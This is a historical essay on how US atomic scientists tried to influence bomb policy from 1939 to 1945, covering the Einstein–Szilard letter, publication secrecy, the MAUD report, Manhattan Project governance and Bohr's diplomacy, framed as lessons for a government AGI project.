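# The atomic scientists' political campaigns, 1939–1946, and their lessons for a state AGI project

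## The bomb project and the people who decided about it

Between 1939 and 1946, some physicists and chemists in the United States tried to change US policy on atomic energy. They first pressed the government to start work on a bomb. In 1945, with the bomb nearly ready, some of them tried to influence how the government would use it, and after the war they lobbied Congress over who should control the technology. The setting for most of this was the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves led the project from September 1942, and it had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Writers on AI policy now cite the case in debates about whether governments should take control of the most capable AI systems.

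### Fission and the two bomb materials

The nucleus of an atom contains protons, whose number determines the element, and neutrons, whose number can vary. Atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons are its isotopes. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions but very differently when a neutron strikes them.

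In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two. Frisch named the process fission. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass becomes energy. Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*, puts the energy released at roughly 200 million electron volts per nucleus, compared with a few electron volts per molecule when paper burns.

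Fission also releases neutrons, about 2.5 on average from uranium-235, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If every neutron caused another fission, one fission would lead to 2.5 more, then about six, then about sixteen, and some sixty rounds would use up a kilogram of uranium-235. In practice many neutrons escape through the surface or are absorbed by other atoms, so the reaction depends on how many neutrons from each fission cause another. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out, and if it is above one, the reaction grows. At exactly one it runs steadily, as in a nuclear reactor, which physicists then called a pile. A small lump loses too many neutrons to sustain the reaction, and the smallest amount that can sustain it is called the critical mass. Nobody knew at first how large that was. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences could say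 only that it lay between 2 and 100 kilograms.

In a bomb, the chain reaction must grow before the metal blows itself apart, so it must rely on fission by fast neutrons. Uranium-235 can sustain such a reaction, but uranium-238 cannot sustain a chain reaction at all, so the first approach to building a bomb was to separate the two. Chemical processes cannot do this, and physical separation is difficult because the isotopes' masses differ by only about one per cent. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), an official Department of Energy history, reports that a single machine of the kind available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

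Plutonium was another possible bomb material. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside a pile, it turns into plutonium-239 after two decays. The chemist Glenn Seaborg's group identified plutonium at Berkeley in February 1941, and Seaborg soon showed that plutonium-239 was 1.7 times as likely to fission as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, it can be extracted by ordinary chemistry. But producing either material required factories far beyond the means of a university, which is why the Army became involved.

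### Four sites and their differences

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, or Met Lab, did the early work on nuclear reactors, then called piles, under the physicist Arthur Compton. On 2 December 1942, a stack of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team had built in a racket court under a university grandstand produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. The laboratory then designed the much larger piles that would make plutonium. In February 1943 DuPont, the chemical company that was to build and run the plants, adopted Chicago's water-cooled design in place of its own. After that the Met Lab became steadily less important. Gosling writes that its scientists served mainly as consultants to DuPont and that its physicists chafed at the company's dominance. In autumn 1944 managers moved as many scientists as they could spare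 from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos.

Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235 and had a pilot plutonium pile. By the end of the war it was the fifth-largest town in the state, and its plants used one-seventh of the country's electric power. Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State, made plutonium in quantity, and its population reached 50,000 in the summer of 1944. Many of the people at these industrial sites did not know what they were making.

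Los Alamos, on a remote mesa in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs under the theoretical physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Its hardest period began as Chicago's work was tapering off. The uranium bomb worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another, and the staff had planned to use the same method for plutonium. They gave this up in July 1944 because plutonium made in a reactor contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope whose stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces met. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Oppenheimer reorganised the whole laboratory around it. Unlike the gun method, implosion needed a full test. That test, code-named Trinity, took place only on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima.

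Most of the early dissent arose in Chicago, and differences in workload were probably much of the reason. By 1944 the Met Lab's scientists had time to think about what would follow the war, while their colleagues at Los Alamos worked to a deadline until the test. This is an inference from the schedule, since nobody surveyed all the sites. Personalities and grievances also mattered. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and the German physicist James Franck, both refugees from Nazism, were leading figures in the protests of 1945. They worked in Chicago among people who already resented losing control of their invention to the Army and a corporation.

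### Compartmentalization and the oath

Groves ran the project by compartmentalization, the rule that each worker learn only what his job required. A chemist who purified plutonium did not need to know the bomb's design or completion date, let alone how officials meant to use it. Staff also signed an oath not to disclose what they learned, and could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act if they broke it.

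Los Alamos was a partial exception to compartmentalization. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves that scientists at an isolated laboratory could talk freely among themselves, since the isolation would keep the secret in. Elsewhere the rule constantly irritated academics. Gosling notes that it also let the managers make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics. A scientist with political worries didn't know the official plans or what people at other sites thought, and the oath barred him from going to the press, Congress or the public, though he could still go to his superiors.

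### The chain of command

The president had final authority over the project. Franklin Roosevelt held the office until April 1945, when Harry Truman succeeded him. In the early years, the project reported to Roosevelt through civilians. After receiving Albert Einstein's 1939 letter, he appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the technical account that the government released in August 1945, lists three Hungarian refugees at the committee's first meeting: Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller.

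They soon lost that footing. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution, won Roosevelt's approval in a meeting of less than ten minutes for a National Defense Research Committee, which absorbed the uranium work. Bush barred foreign-born scientists from committee membership, for security, and blocked further publication on uranium. He made an exception in 1941 for the Italian-born Fermi, whom he brought in to head theoretical studies. By then Bush was directing the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development and reporting straight to the president. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, succeeded him as head of the committee. Smyth credits Bush with deciding, late in 1941, that the chance of a bomb in time for the war justified an all-out effort.

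The Top Policy Group now set broad policy. Its five members were Bush, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall. In 1942 the Army took charge of construction and put Groves in command of the entire project, under a Military Policy Committee with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. Bush hoped the arrangement would give scientists better access to decisions. Gosling judges that the 1942 change turned an effort dominated by research scientists into an Army construction enterprise in which the scientists played a supporting role.

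Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Truman, who had been vice president for less than three months, knew very little about the bomb until Stimson briefed him on 25 April, with Groves present for part of the meeting. Stimson told him that a select committee was being formed to recommend what the government and Congress should do when full secrecy ended (Stimson 1945, *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman*).

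### The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel

This became the Interim Committee, which first met on 9 May 1945. Stimson chaired it, and his assistant George Harrison, an insurance executive, stood in for him. The other members were Bush, Conant, Karl Compton (president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Arthur's brother), Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, Assistant Secretary of State William Clayton, and James Byrnes, a former senator who represented Truman and soon became secretary of state.

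The Interim Committee's written remit, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), covered wartime controls, publicity, and postwar research, regulation and legislation. It did not mention using the bomb against Japan, but the committee took up that question anyway, and official histories describe advice on wartime use as part of its task. Groves later said that the aim was less to get advice than to make clear to the public and to foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. He had his own reasons for remembering it that way, but he was close to the committee, though not a member. The notes of the Interim Committee (1945) for 19 July show that four of the eight members attended, with Harrison presiding, and that Groves was there by invitation, along with the two lawyers who were drafting what became the May–Johnson bill.

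The committee also appointed a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Arthur Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* says the panel was meant to connect the project's scientists with the policymakers. Its members attended the meeting of 31 May and gave written advice on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They were allowed to tell their staffs that the committee existed and that they had been free to speak their minds to it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says the panel was also partly meant to calm discontent in the laboratories. That is plausible, although the two protests the museum cites as examples, the Franck Report and Szilard's petition, both came after the panel was appointed.

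A scientist's influence in 1945 depended heavily on his official position. Bush and Conant sat on the committee and had dealt with the White House for years. The four panelists could speak to Stimson and his colleagues, but only as advisers. Everyone else had to go through a laboratory director. In Chicago, where the dissenters worked, the director was Arthur Compton, who was also one of the four panelists. Szilard had attended the first official meeting on uranium in 1939, but by 1945 he held no position that let him put questions to the people deciding.

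### Chronology, 1933–1947

Most of the dates below follow Gosling. Nagamiya dates the first federal money to October 1939, and Gosling dates it to February 1940. Gosling's date is better because the Uranium Committee did not recommend buying materials until 1 November 1939.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard, in London, conceives of a nuclear chain reaction |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in Berlin |
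| 26 January 1939 | Niels Bohr reports the discovery to physicists in Washington |
| 2 August 1939 | Date of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |
| 11–12 October 1939 | The economist Alexander Sachs presents the letter to Roosevelt |
| 21 October 1939 | The Uranium Committee holds its first meeting |
| February 1940 | The government makes its first outlay, $6,000 |
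| June 1940 | Bush's National Defense Research Committee takes over uranium research |
| 28 June 1941 | Roosevelt creates the Office of Scientific Research and Development |
| July 1941 | Bush and Conant receive a British report that a bomb is feasible |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Bush to find out whether a bomb is possible and at what cost |
| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor |
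| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt returns Bush's report with his approval |
| 13 August 1942 | The Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District |
| 17 September 1942 | Groves takes command |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's pile in Chicago achieves a chain reaction |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt authorises full-scale plants |
| Spring 1943 | Scientists begin work at Los Alamos |
| 17 July 1944 | Los Alamos abandons the plutonium gun |
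| Second half of 1944 | Met Lab scientists write the "Prospectus on Nucleonics" on postwar policy |
| 30 September 1944 | Bush and Conant urge international agreements to prevent an arms race |
| 2 February 1945 | Los Alamos receives its first plutonium from Hanford |
| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies; Truman becomes president |
| 25 April 1945 | Stimson and Groves brief Truman |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
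| 9 May 1945 | The Interim Committee first meets |
| 25 May 1945 | Szilard calls at the White House, which refers him to Byrnes |
| 31 May–1 June 1945 | The Interim Committee favours using the bomb on Japan without warning |
| 11 June 1945 | Franck's committee at the Met Lab completes its report |
| 16 June 1945 | The Scientific Panel sees no acceptable alternative to military use |
| 21 June 1945 | The Interim Committee reaffirms its advice |
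| 16 July 1945 | Trinity test |
| 17 July 1945 | Date of the final version of Szilard's petition to Truman |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |
| 3 October 1945 | The May–Johnson bill enters Congress |
| 20 December 1945 | Senator Brien McMahon introduces his rival bill |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control |
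| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the amended McMahon bill as the Atomic Energy Act |
| 1 January 1947 | The civilian Atomic Energy Commission takes over from the Manhattan Project |

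## Persuading the government to start: the Einstein–Szilard letter

Before any physicist asked the US government for help, Leo Szilard tried to stop his colleagues from publishing. He heard about fission from Eugene Wigner in Princeton in January 1939. He saw at once that the splitting nucleus might release neutrons, which could make possible the chain reaction he had first imagined in 1933. He expected a war in Europe and wanted American, British and French physicists to keep any such result from the Germans.

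### Keeping results out of print

Szilard told this story in his *Reminiscences*, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. He taped them long afterwards, so the dialogue rests on his memory, though surviving letters fix many of the dates. He first tried to warn Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University in New York, through another Columbia physicist, Isidor Rabi. Fermi's reply was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

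On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France, to propose that nobody publish if the neutrons turned out to exist. He then borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March detected the neutrons in an experiment with Walter Zinn at Columbia. Fermi's group found them too. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to hold them. Fermi still favoured publishing but agreed to go along with the majority.

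The agreement lasted only until Joliot's group reported the same discovery in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard wanted the Americans to keep withholding their results anyway. He argued that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy, since they could read his results and he could not read theirs. Fermi refused, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department. Pegram chose to publish, partly because Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the results, though Szilard had told him under a promise of secrecy.

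Accounts differ on why Joliot refused. Smyth attributes it to a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Joliot and Fermi had a conflict of interest, because each wanted credit for hard-won discoveries. Some of the resistance was principled. Niels Bohr thought that science should be open and stand above national disputes, although Smyth records that he cooperated with Szilard's group. The pact was voluntary and covered only a few laboratories, so one refusal was enough to end it. Joliot's group published again on 22 April, estimating how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate was too high, but it left little doubt that a chain reaction might work. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office followed.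 The timing suggests that the French papers helped prompt the German effort.

The second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. In April the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to screen papers on uranium, and journal editors began sending it doubtful cases. Participation was voluntary, and some sensitive findings were still published, including the discovery by Edwin McMillan's group at Berkeley of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. But in May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper explaining how uranium-238 might yield a new fissionable element, and asked whether he should hold it back. He chose Szilard because Szilard was by then known for worrying about secrecy. Szilard saw that such an element would remove the need to separate isotopes, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

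### The graphite measurement

The most important result the Americans withheld was about graphite. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A reactor running on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen, does this well but was very scarce. Graphite was cheap, but nobody knew how many neutrons it would absorb.

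Fermi measured graphite's absorption of neutrons in spring 1940, and it was low enough to make a graphite reactor look promising. When Szilard suggested keeping the number private, Fermi lost his temper. Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave way.

German scientists made the same measurement, got a wrong answer, and turned to heavy water. Their main source was a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes the Oak Ridge historian Arvin Quist, who thought the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American figure. If he was right, Szilard's request was one of the most effective things any of the physicists did.

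There are good reasons to doubt that withholding the graphite figure mattered so much. Soviet physicists published accurate values for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and as Ord notes, the Germans do not seem to have noticed. They might have paid more attention to a paper by Fermi, who had won a Nobel Prize, but nobody can know. They also had difficulties besides the moderator. They did most of their reactor experiments with uranium in layers, and tried the more efficient lattice only in February 1945. Even with heavy water, they had shown by April 1942 that a pile could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, about three months before the Americans. Withholding the figure probably denied Germany a cheaper route to a reactor, but it is much harder to argue that it prevented a German bomb.

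Secrecy also worked against the Americans, because Soviet physicists worked out that the United States had a bomb project when well-known names stopped appearing in the journals. The system lasted far longer than its founders had intended. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that physicists' self-censorship grew by stages into review by journals, then secrecy under civilian officials, and finally secrecy under the Army. He considers this Szilard's most important influence on the bomb's history, more important than the letter.

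### Drafting and delivering the letter

The letter to Roosevelt began as a letter to Belgium. In early July 1939 Szilard calculated that a pile of graphite and uranium could probably sustain a chain reaction. Fermi had left for the summer, and Pegram thought nothing useful could happen before autumn. Szilard and Wigner worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard remembered that Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so he and Wigner drove to Long Island, where Einstein was on holiday.

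Einstein had not heard of a chain reaction in uranium, but he understood the implications quickly. He preferred to write to a Belgian cabinet minister he knew. Wigner insisted that they first give the State Department a chance to object. Szilard was uneasy about this plan and asked a fellow refugee, the economist Gustav Stolper, how people in America dealt with the government. Stolper sent him to Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who had worked for the New Deal. Sachs told Szilard not to bother with departments and said he would personally deliver a letter to the president if Einstein wrote one.

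Szilard went back to Long Island, this time with Edward Teller, and afterwards wrote a short and a long version of the letter. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939. It said that recent work by Fermi, Szilard and Joliot made a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium probable in the near future, and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, though less certain. One such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, perhaps unofficially. That person could keep government departments informed, watch over the supply of uranium ore, and help raise money for experiments from private donors and industrial laboratories. The letter ended with two signs of German interest: Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken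 over, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

The Einstein–Szilard letter proposed a contact man and some help with fundraising, and Szilard said that his group wanted the government's blessing rather than its money. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* overstates the proposal when it describes the letter as advocating a Manhattan Project.

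Sachs held the letter for about eight weeks. War broke out in Europe, and after September passed without a meeting, Szilard, Wigner and Teller agreed to give him two more weeks before trying another route. Sachs saw Roosevelt on 11 October and, by his own account, read him a summary that Sachs had written himself. Roosevelt responded by appointing the committee under Lyman Briggs.

### What the first $6,000 bought

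Szilard's account of the committee's first meeting, on 21 October, explains how the sum came about. The physicists had planned to seek official recognition and then ask foundations for money. Five days before the meeting, Szilard had asked the Union Carbide and Carbon Corporation to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, and its research director had hesitated to gamble with the stockholders' money. The physicists expected such requests to go better with the government behind them. At the meeting, however, Teller passed on a colleague's view that the work could use no more than $15,000, and the Army's representative, Colonel Keith Adamson, asked how much they needed. Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow.

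Adamson then lectured them that a new weapon usually took two wars to prove itself, and that in any case morale won wars. Wigner replied politely that if morale was what mattered, perhaps the Army's budget could be cut. Adamson then told them they could have their $2,000.

The committee's report of 1 November mentioned both atomic power and a bomb, and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. On 20 February 1940, four months after the meeting, Briggs reported that the Army and Navy had transferred $6,000. This is the figure usually cited, but Adamson had promised only a third of that at the meeting. By November 1940 the scientists had spent about $3,200.

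By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and spring 1940. Szilard had done the most to promote secrecy, but in February 1940 he decided to get the government's attention by threatening to publish the one thing he had that it might want to control. He wrote a paper on how to build a graphite–uranium pile, sent it to the *Physical Review* with a request to delay publication, and showed it to Einstein. Einstein wrote to Sachs that the paper would appear unless someone held it up, and Sachs forwarded this to Roosevelt. The threat worked at least as far as getting a meeting, and the committee met again in late April.

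### The slow period and the British report

Funding remained small. A special advisory group met in June 1940 and discussed much larger sums. Szilard recalled Briggs telling its members that the group would dissolve that day, because Congress might object if the money was wasted on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. Szilard blamed the dissolution for a six-month standstill. Smyth explains the delay differently, saying that Vannevar Bush's new National Defense Research Committee took over the work before anyone could act on the group's recommendations. Both probably contributed. Columbia received a $40,000 contract in November 1940. A year later, the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in all, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

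Scientists in Britain had moved faster on the bomb itself. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Austrian and German refugees working in England, calculated the critical mass for fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. They got a pound or two, whereas an estimate published in France the year before had been 44 tons for a bare sphere. Their figure was too low, but they had shown that a bomb might fit in an aircraft, and the British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. The American programme had concentrated for two years on slow neutrons, which would not work in a bomb.

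The MAUD report of July 1941 concluded that a bomb was feasible and would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. It estimated that a plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants for uranium-235 cost more than forty times as much. An accurate estimate might have been less persuasive.

Ord recounts that the British heard nothing, so Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in their programme, flew to the United States and found that Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant took the findings to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, who began pressing for a larger effort. Briggs had kept the report from the physicists who might have pushed Bush to act on it, but Smyth records that Bush and James Conant had seen a draft informally that summer. In September Lawrence and Arthur Compton urged Conant to order a new review.

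On 9 October 1941 Bush took the question to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace, and summarised the British findings, which were the most encouraging evidence he had. The American reviewers did not submit their report until 6 November, and the two American scientists whom the programme sent to England had not yet left. Roosevelt agreed to broaden the programme, reorganise it, pay for it from a special source and exchange information fully with Britain. He was approving an intensive investigation, and did not authorise full-scale plants until December 1942.

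### How much the letter caused

The traditional view is that the letter started the US government's atomic programme. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says that it eventually led to the Manhattan Project, and Ord gives Szilard the largest role in getting the government involved. Roosevelt created the first official uranium committee because Sachs brought him the letter, and earlier approaches had failed. In March 1939 Pegram had arranged for Fermi to brief the Navy, which asked only to be kept informed. In July a Navy adviser told Szilard that the Navy had almost no way to pay for such research.

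In the interview with Grace, Wellerstein argues that the letter made little difference. The committee's job was to fund experiments, and it was not working towards a bomb. By about 1941 American officials thought reactors were probably feasible but bombs were too difficult to justify the effort. The British report changed their minds, and Bush took control of the work and expanded it. Wellerstein suspects that if Einstein had never written, the Navy's research laboratory or Bush's committee would have taken up uranium, and the bomb would have arrived at much the same time. He calls this speculative, and says most historians would accept his account but put it less strongly.

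Wellerstein has the better explanation of the decision to build a bomb. The letter produced only $6,000 in four months and about $300,000 in two years, and it would have produced more if it had decided the matter. He is less convincing on the Navy, because its adviser had just turned Szilard down. But Bush's committee would very likely have taken an interest by mid-1940 even without the letter.

The letter's clearest effect was on reactors. The $6,000 paid for the graphite that Fermi measured in 1940. Sachs used the result to argue for more support, and the $40,000 contract followed. This work led to Fermi's pile in Chicago and to the reactors that made plutonium. The British had decided to concentrate on uranium-235 rather than plutonium, so their report could not have supplied this part of the programme. The letter may have brought the plutonium bomb forward by some months, though nobody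 can say how many, since Bush might have funded the same experiments without it.

Scientists were important on either reading. Frisch, Peierls, Oliphant and Lawrence had the influence on the bomb decision that people usually attribute to Szilard and Einstein. They succeeded because they had a specific calculation and because it reached Bush, an official who could get large sums from the president.

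### The race with Germany

Szilard, Frisch and many others said they worked on a bomb because Germany might get one first. In 1939 they had good grounds to fear this. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany controlled the Czech uranium mines and still had first-rate physicists, although many had fled. By the Uranium Committee's April 1940 meeting, members had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. Frisch later said that the idea was reasonably obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

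Many physicists did not share Szilard's urgency. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission*, their study of reactions to the discovery of fission during 1939, that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge, but most nuclear physicists thought it a problem for the next generation. Szilard's group was unusual in taking seriously the chance that a bomb could come sooner.

Germany did have a programme, and at first it had more official support than the American one. In June 1942 the Nazi leadership decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected it to take three or four years, too late to affect the war. It would also have taken materials and workers needed for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the project, could not rule out that a fission explosion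 would ignite the atmosphere. The first two reasons would have been enough without the third. Reactor research continued on a modest scale.

General Groves took command of the Manhattan Project three months after that decision. By Ord's figures, the United States had spent about $15 million on the bomb before then, and spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three years. It therefore spent about 99 per cent of the money after Germany had dropped out of the race.

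The Americans could not have known this in June 1942, but they could have tried harder to find out. Ord is puzzled that the Allies spied so little on the German programme, since fear of it was a main reason for their own and they were willing to attack the Norwegian heavy-water plant repeatedly. The main search came only after the Allied armies had landed in Europe. In November 1944 Alsos, an American mission that followed the armies to look for German atomic research, found papers in Strasbourg showing that the work was still at the laboratory stage and that Germany had no bomb in prospect.

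So the original belief was reasonable, and the failure was in not checking it later. When Roosevelt authorised the full-scale plants in December 1942, a serious attempt to learn what Germany was doing would have cost almost nothing compared with the plants. Even a reassuring answer might not have stopped the project, since intelligence could be wrong and a mistake might have been disastrous. But officials would have had to say what the bomb was for if Germany didn't have one.

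Belfield argues that the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and he uses the case to warn against assuming a race in AI. That estimate depends on whether the United States would have spent as much in peacetime, which is hard to judge. If Wellerstein is right about the letter, much of the responsibility shifts from Szilard and Einstein to the scientists behind the British report.

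### Rotblat leaves and Einstein regrets

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission in early 1944. He had told himself that working on the bomb was justified as a way to deter Hitler from using one. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the mission, told him of intelligence that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and had left by the end of the year. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project for that reason.

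Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on anyone else. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they never heard his argument. Many might have stayed even if they had. Rotblat later recalled that the most common reason people gave for continuing was scientific curiosity about whether the theory worked. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. For most of them, the goal had shifted from deterring Germany to finishing the bomb. Szilard also stayed, and in 1945 he turned to influencing how the government would use it.

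Einstein played no part in the Manhattan Project. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. He regretted a decision based on information that turned out to be wrong, but he did not say that fearing a German bomb had been foolish. He also assumed his letter had mattered a great deal, which is less certain than he believed.

### A request without conditions

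Neither the letter nor the approaches that followed it set any terms. Einstein did not ask Roosevelt to use a bomb only to deter Germany, to consult the physicists before using one, or to plan how to control the technology after the war. In August 1939 such requests would have seemed premature, because nobody knew whether a bomb was possible and the physicists wanted only enough graphite to find out.

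The scientists had some leverage, though. In February 1940 Szilard held results that the government would not want Germany to read, and he demanded only faster work in return for keeping them quiet. Four months later Bush's reorganisation left Szilard, Wigner and Teller without any formal say in the programme. When Roosevelt approved its expansion in October 1941, he reserved policy questions for a handful of senior officials, and Bush told the scientists to leave those questions alone.

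## Raising postwar questions from inside a secret project

By 1944 a bomb looked likely, and some people inside the Manhattan Project no longer accepted Vannevar Bush's rule that scientists should leave policy alone. They wanted the government to decide, before the war ended, what it would do when other countries could build bombs too. Niels Bohr went to Roosevelt and to Winston Churchill, the British prime minister. Bush himself and James Conant wrote to Stimson, scientists at the Met Lab sent papers up through Arthur Compton, and Leo Szilard went to the White House. Nearly all of them feared an arms race with the Soviet Union, but secrecy kept them from finding out how much they agreed.

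### Who could talk to whom

Compartmentalization began before the Army took control of the project. In *The Intellectual Migration* Szilard recalled that after the reorganisation of 1940 the Columbia chemist Harold Urey had orders not to discuss with him or Fermi whether uranium-235 could be produced in quantity. Szilard thought this was why the British told the American government that a uranium-235 bomb was practicable before any American physicist did. But he had a grievance against the administrators, and the Americans had also overlooked fast neutrons, so the order was at most part of the reason.

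In April 1943 the Met Lab passed from Bush's civilian office to the Army, so the only superiors a worried Chicago scientist could turn to were Compton and, above him, Groves. Szilard saw no point in talking to Groves, Bush or Conant, and knew of no other official he could approach. The president was the only person he felt sure he was entitled to write to.

Someone else had already tried to reach Roosevelt outside official channels. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that Bush reminded Roosevelt of a man, whose name Bush had forgotten, who had insisted on seeing the president. "Yes, he saw my wife," Roosevelt said. Bush explained that a group of physicists had been somewhat disgruntled, but had shown no recent inclination to take their ideas to outsiders. The memo doesn't describe those ideas. Bush saw an appeal outside channels as a discipline problem, and he thought he had dealt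 with it.

Groves went much further with Szilard, who came from an enemy country and regularly ignored his superiors. In October 1942, a few weeks after taking command, Groves drafted a letter for Stimson's signature asking the attorney general to intern Szilard for the rest of the war. Stimson refused. Army agents then followed Szilard, and in 1943 Groves told them to continue although they had found nothing. The FBI also watched him.

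### Bohr's private diplomacy

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became a consultant to the project. He wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union, before the bomb was ready, about controlling atomic weapons. As Gosling explains, Bohr knew that the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942, and he expected them to do everything they could to catch up. By staying silent, the Western allies would therefore lose Soviet trust without keeping the project secret from Moscow.

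Bohr had no policy post, so he relied on his fame and his friends. He insisted on seeing Churchill, who met him in May 1944 but was not persuaded. In Washington he confided in Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew Roosevelt well. Frankfurter told the president that he was very worried about how governments would handle the project after the war, and pressed him to see Bohr. Roosevelt met Bohr in August and heard him out.

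Three weeks later Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, the president's home in New York State. Their *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) rejected the suggestion that the world should be told about "tube alloys", the British code name for the work, with a view to international control. They agreed that they might perhaps use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and that their countries would go on collaborating after the war. The last paragraph called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The paper is dated 18 September, but Churchill's secretary wrote "actually 19th" on the British copy.

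Neither man wrote down his reasons. The second paragraph suggests that they hoped to keep the bomb an Anglo-American possession. Roosevelt was also alarmed by how Bohr had reached him. On 22 September he asked Bush how much Bohr knew, whether anyone trusted him, and how Frankfurter, a judge, had heard of the project. Bohr had also declined an invitation to visit Russia. The next day, four or five days after the aide-mémoire, Bush and Groves agreed that Bohr was unlikely to reveal the more secret parts of the work, and that he had probably told Frankfurter only well-known physics.

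Bush also misunderstood Bohr's proposal. He believed that Bohr wanted to disclose the project at once, threaten Germany with it, and have Britain and the United States jointly control atomic energy and keep the peace after the war. The last part is almost the opposite of Bohr's idea. Bohr had made his case in private conversations with Roosevelt and Churchill, and nobody who advised Roosevelt on the bomb had understood it well enough to defend it. A better-prepared approach might have kept Roosevelt's interest for longer, but it would probably still have failed with Churchill, who opposed the whole idea.

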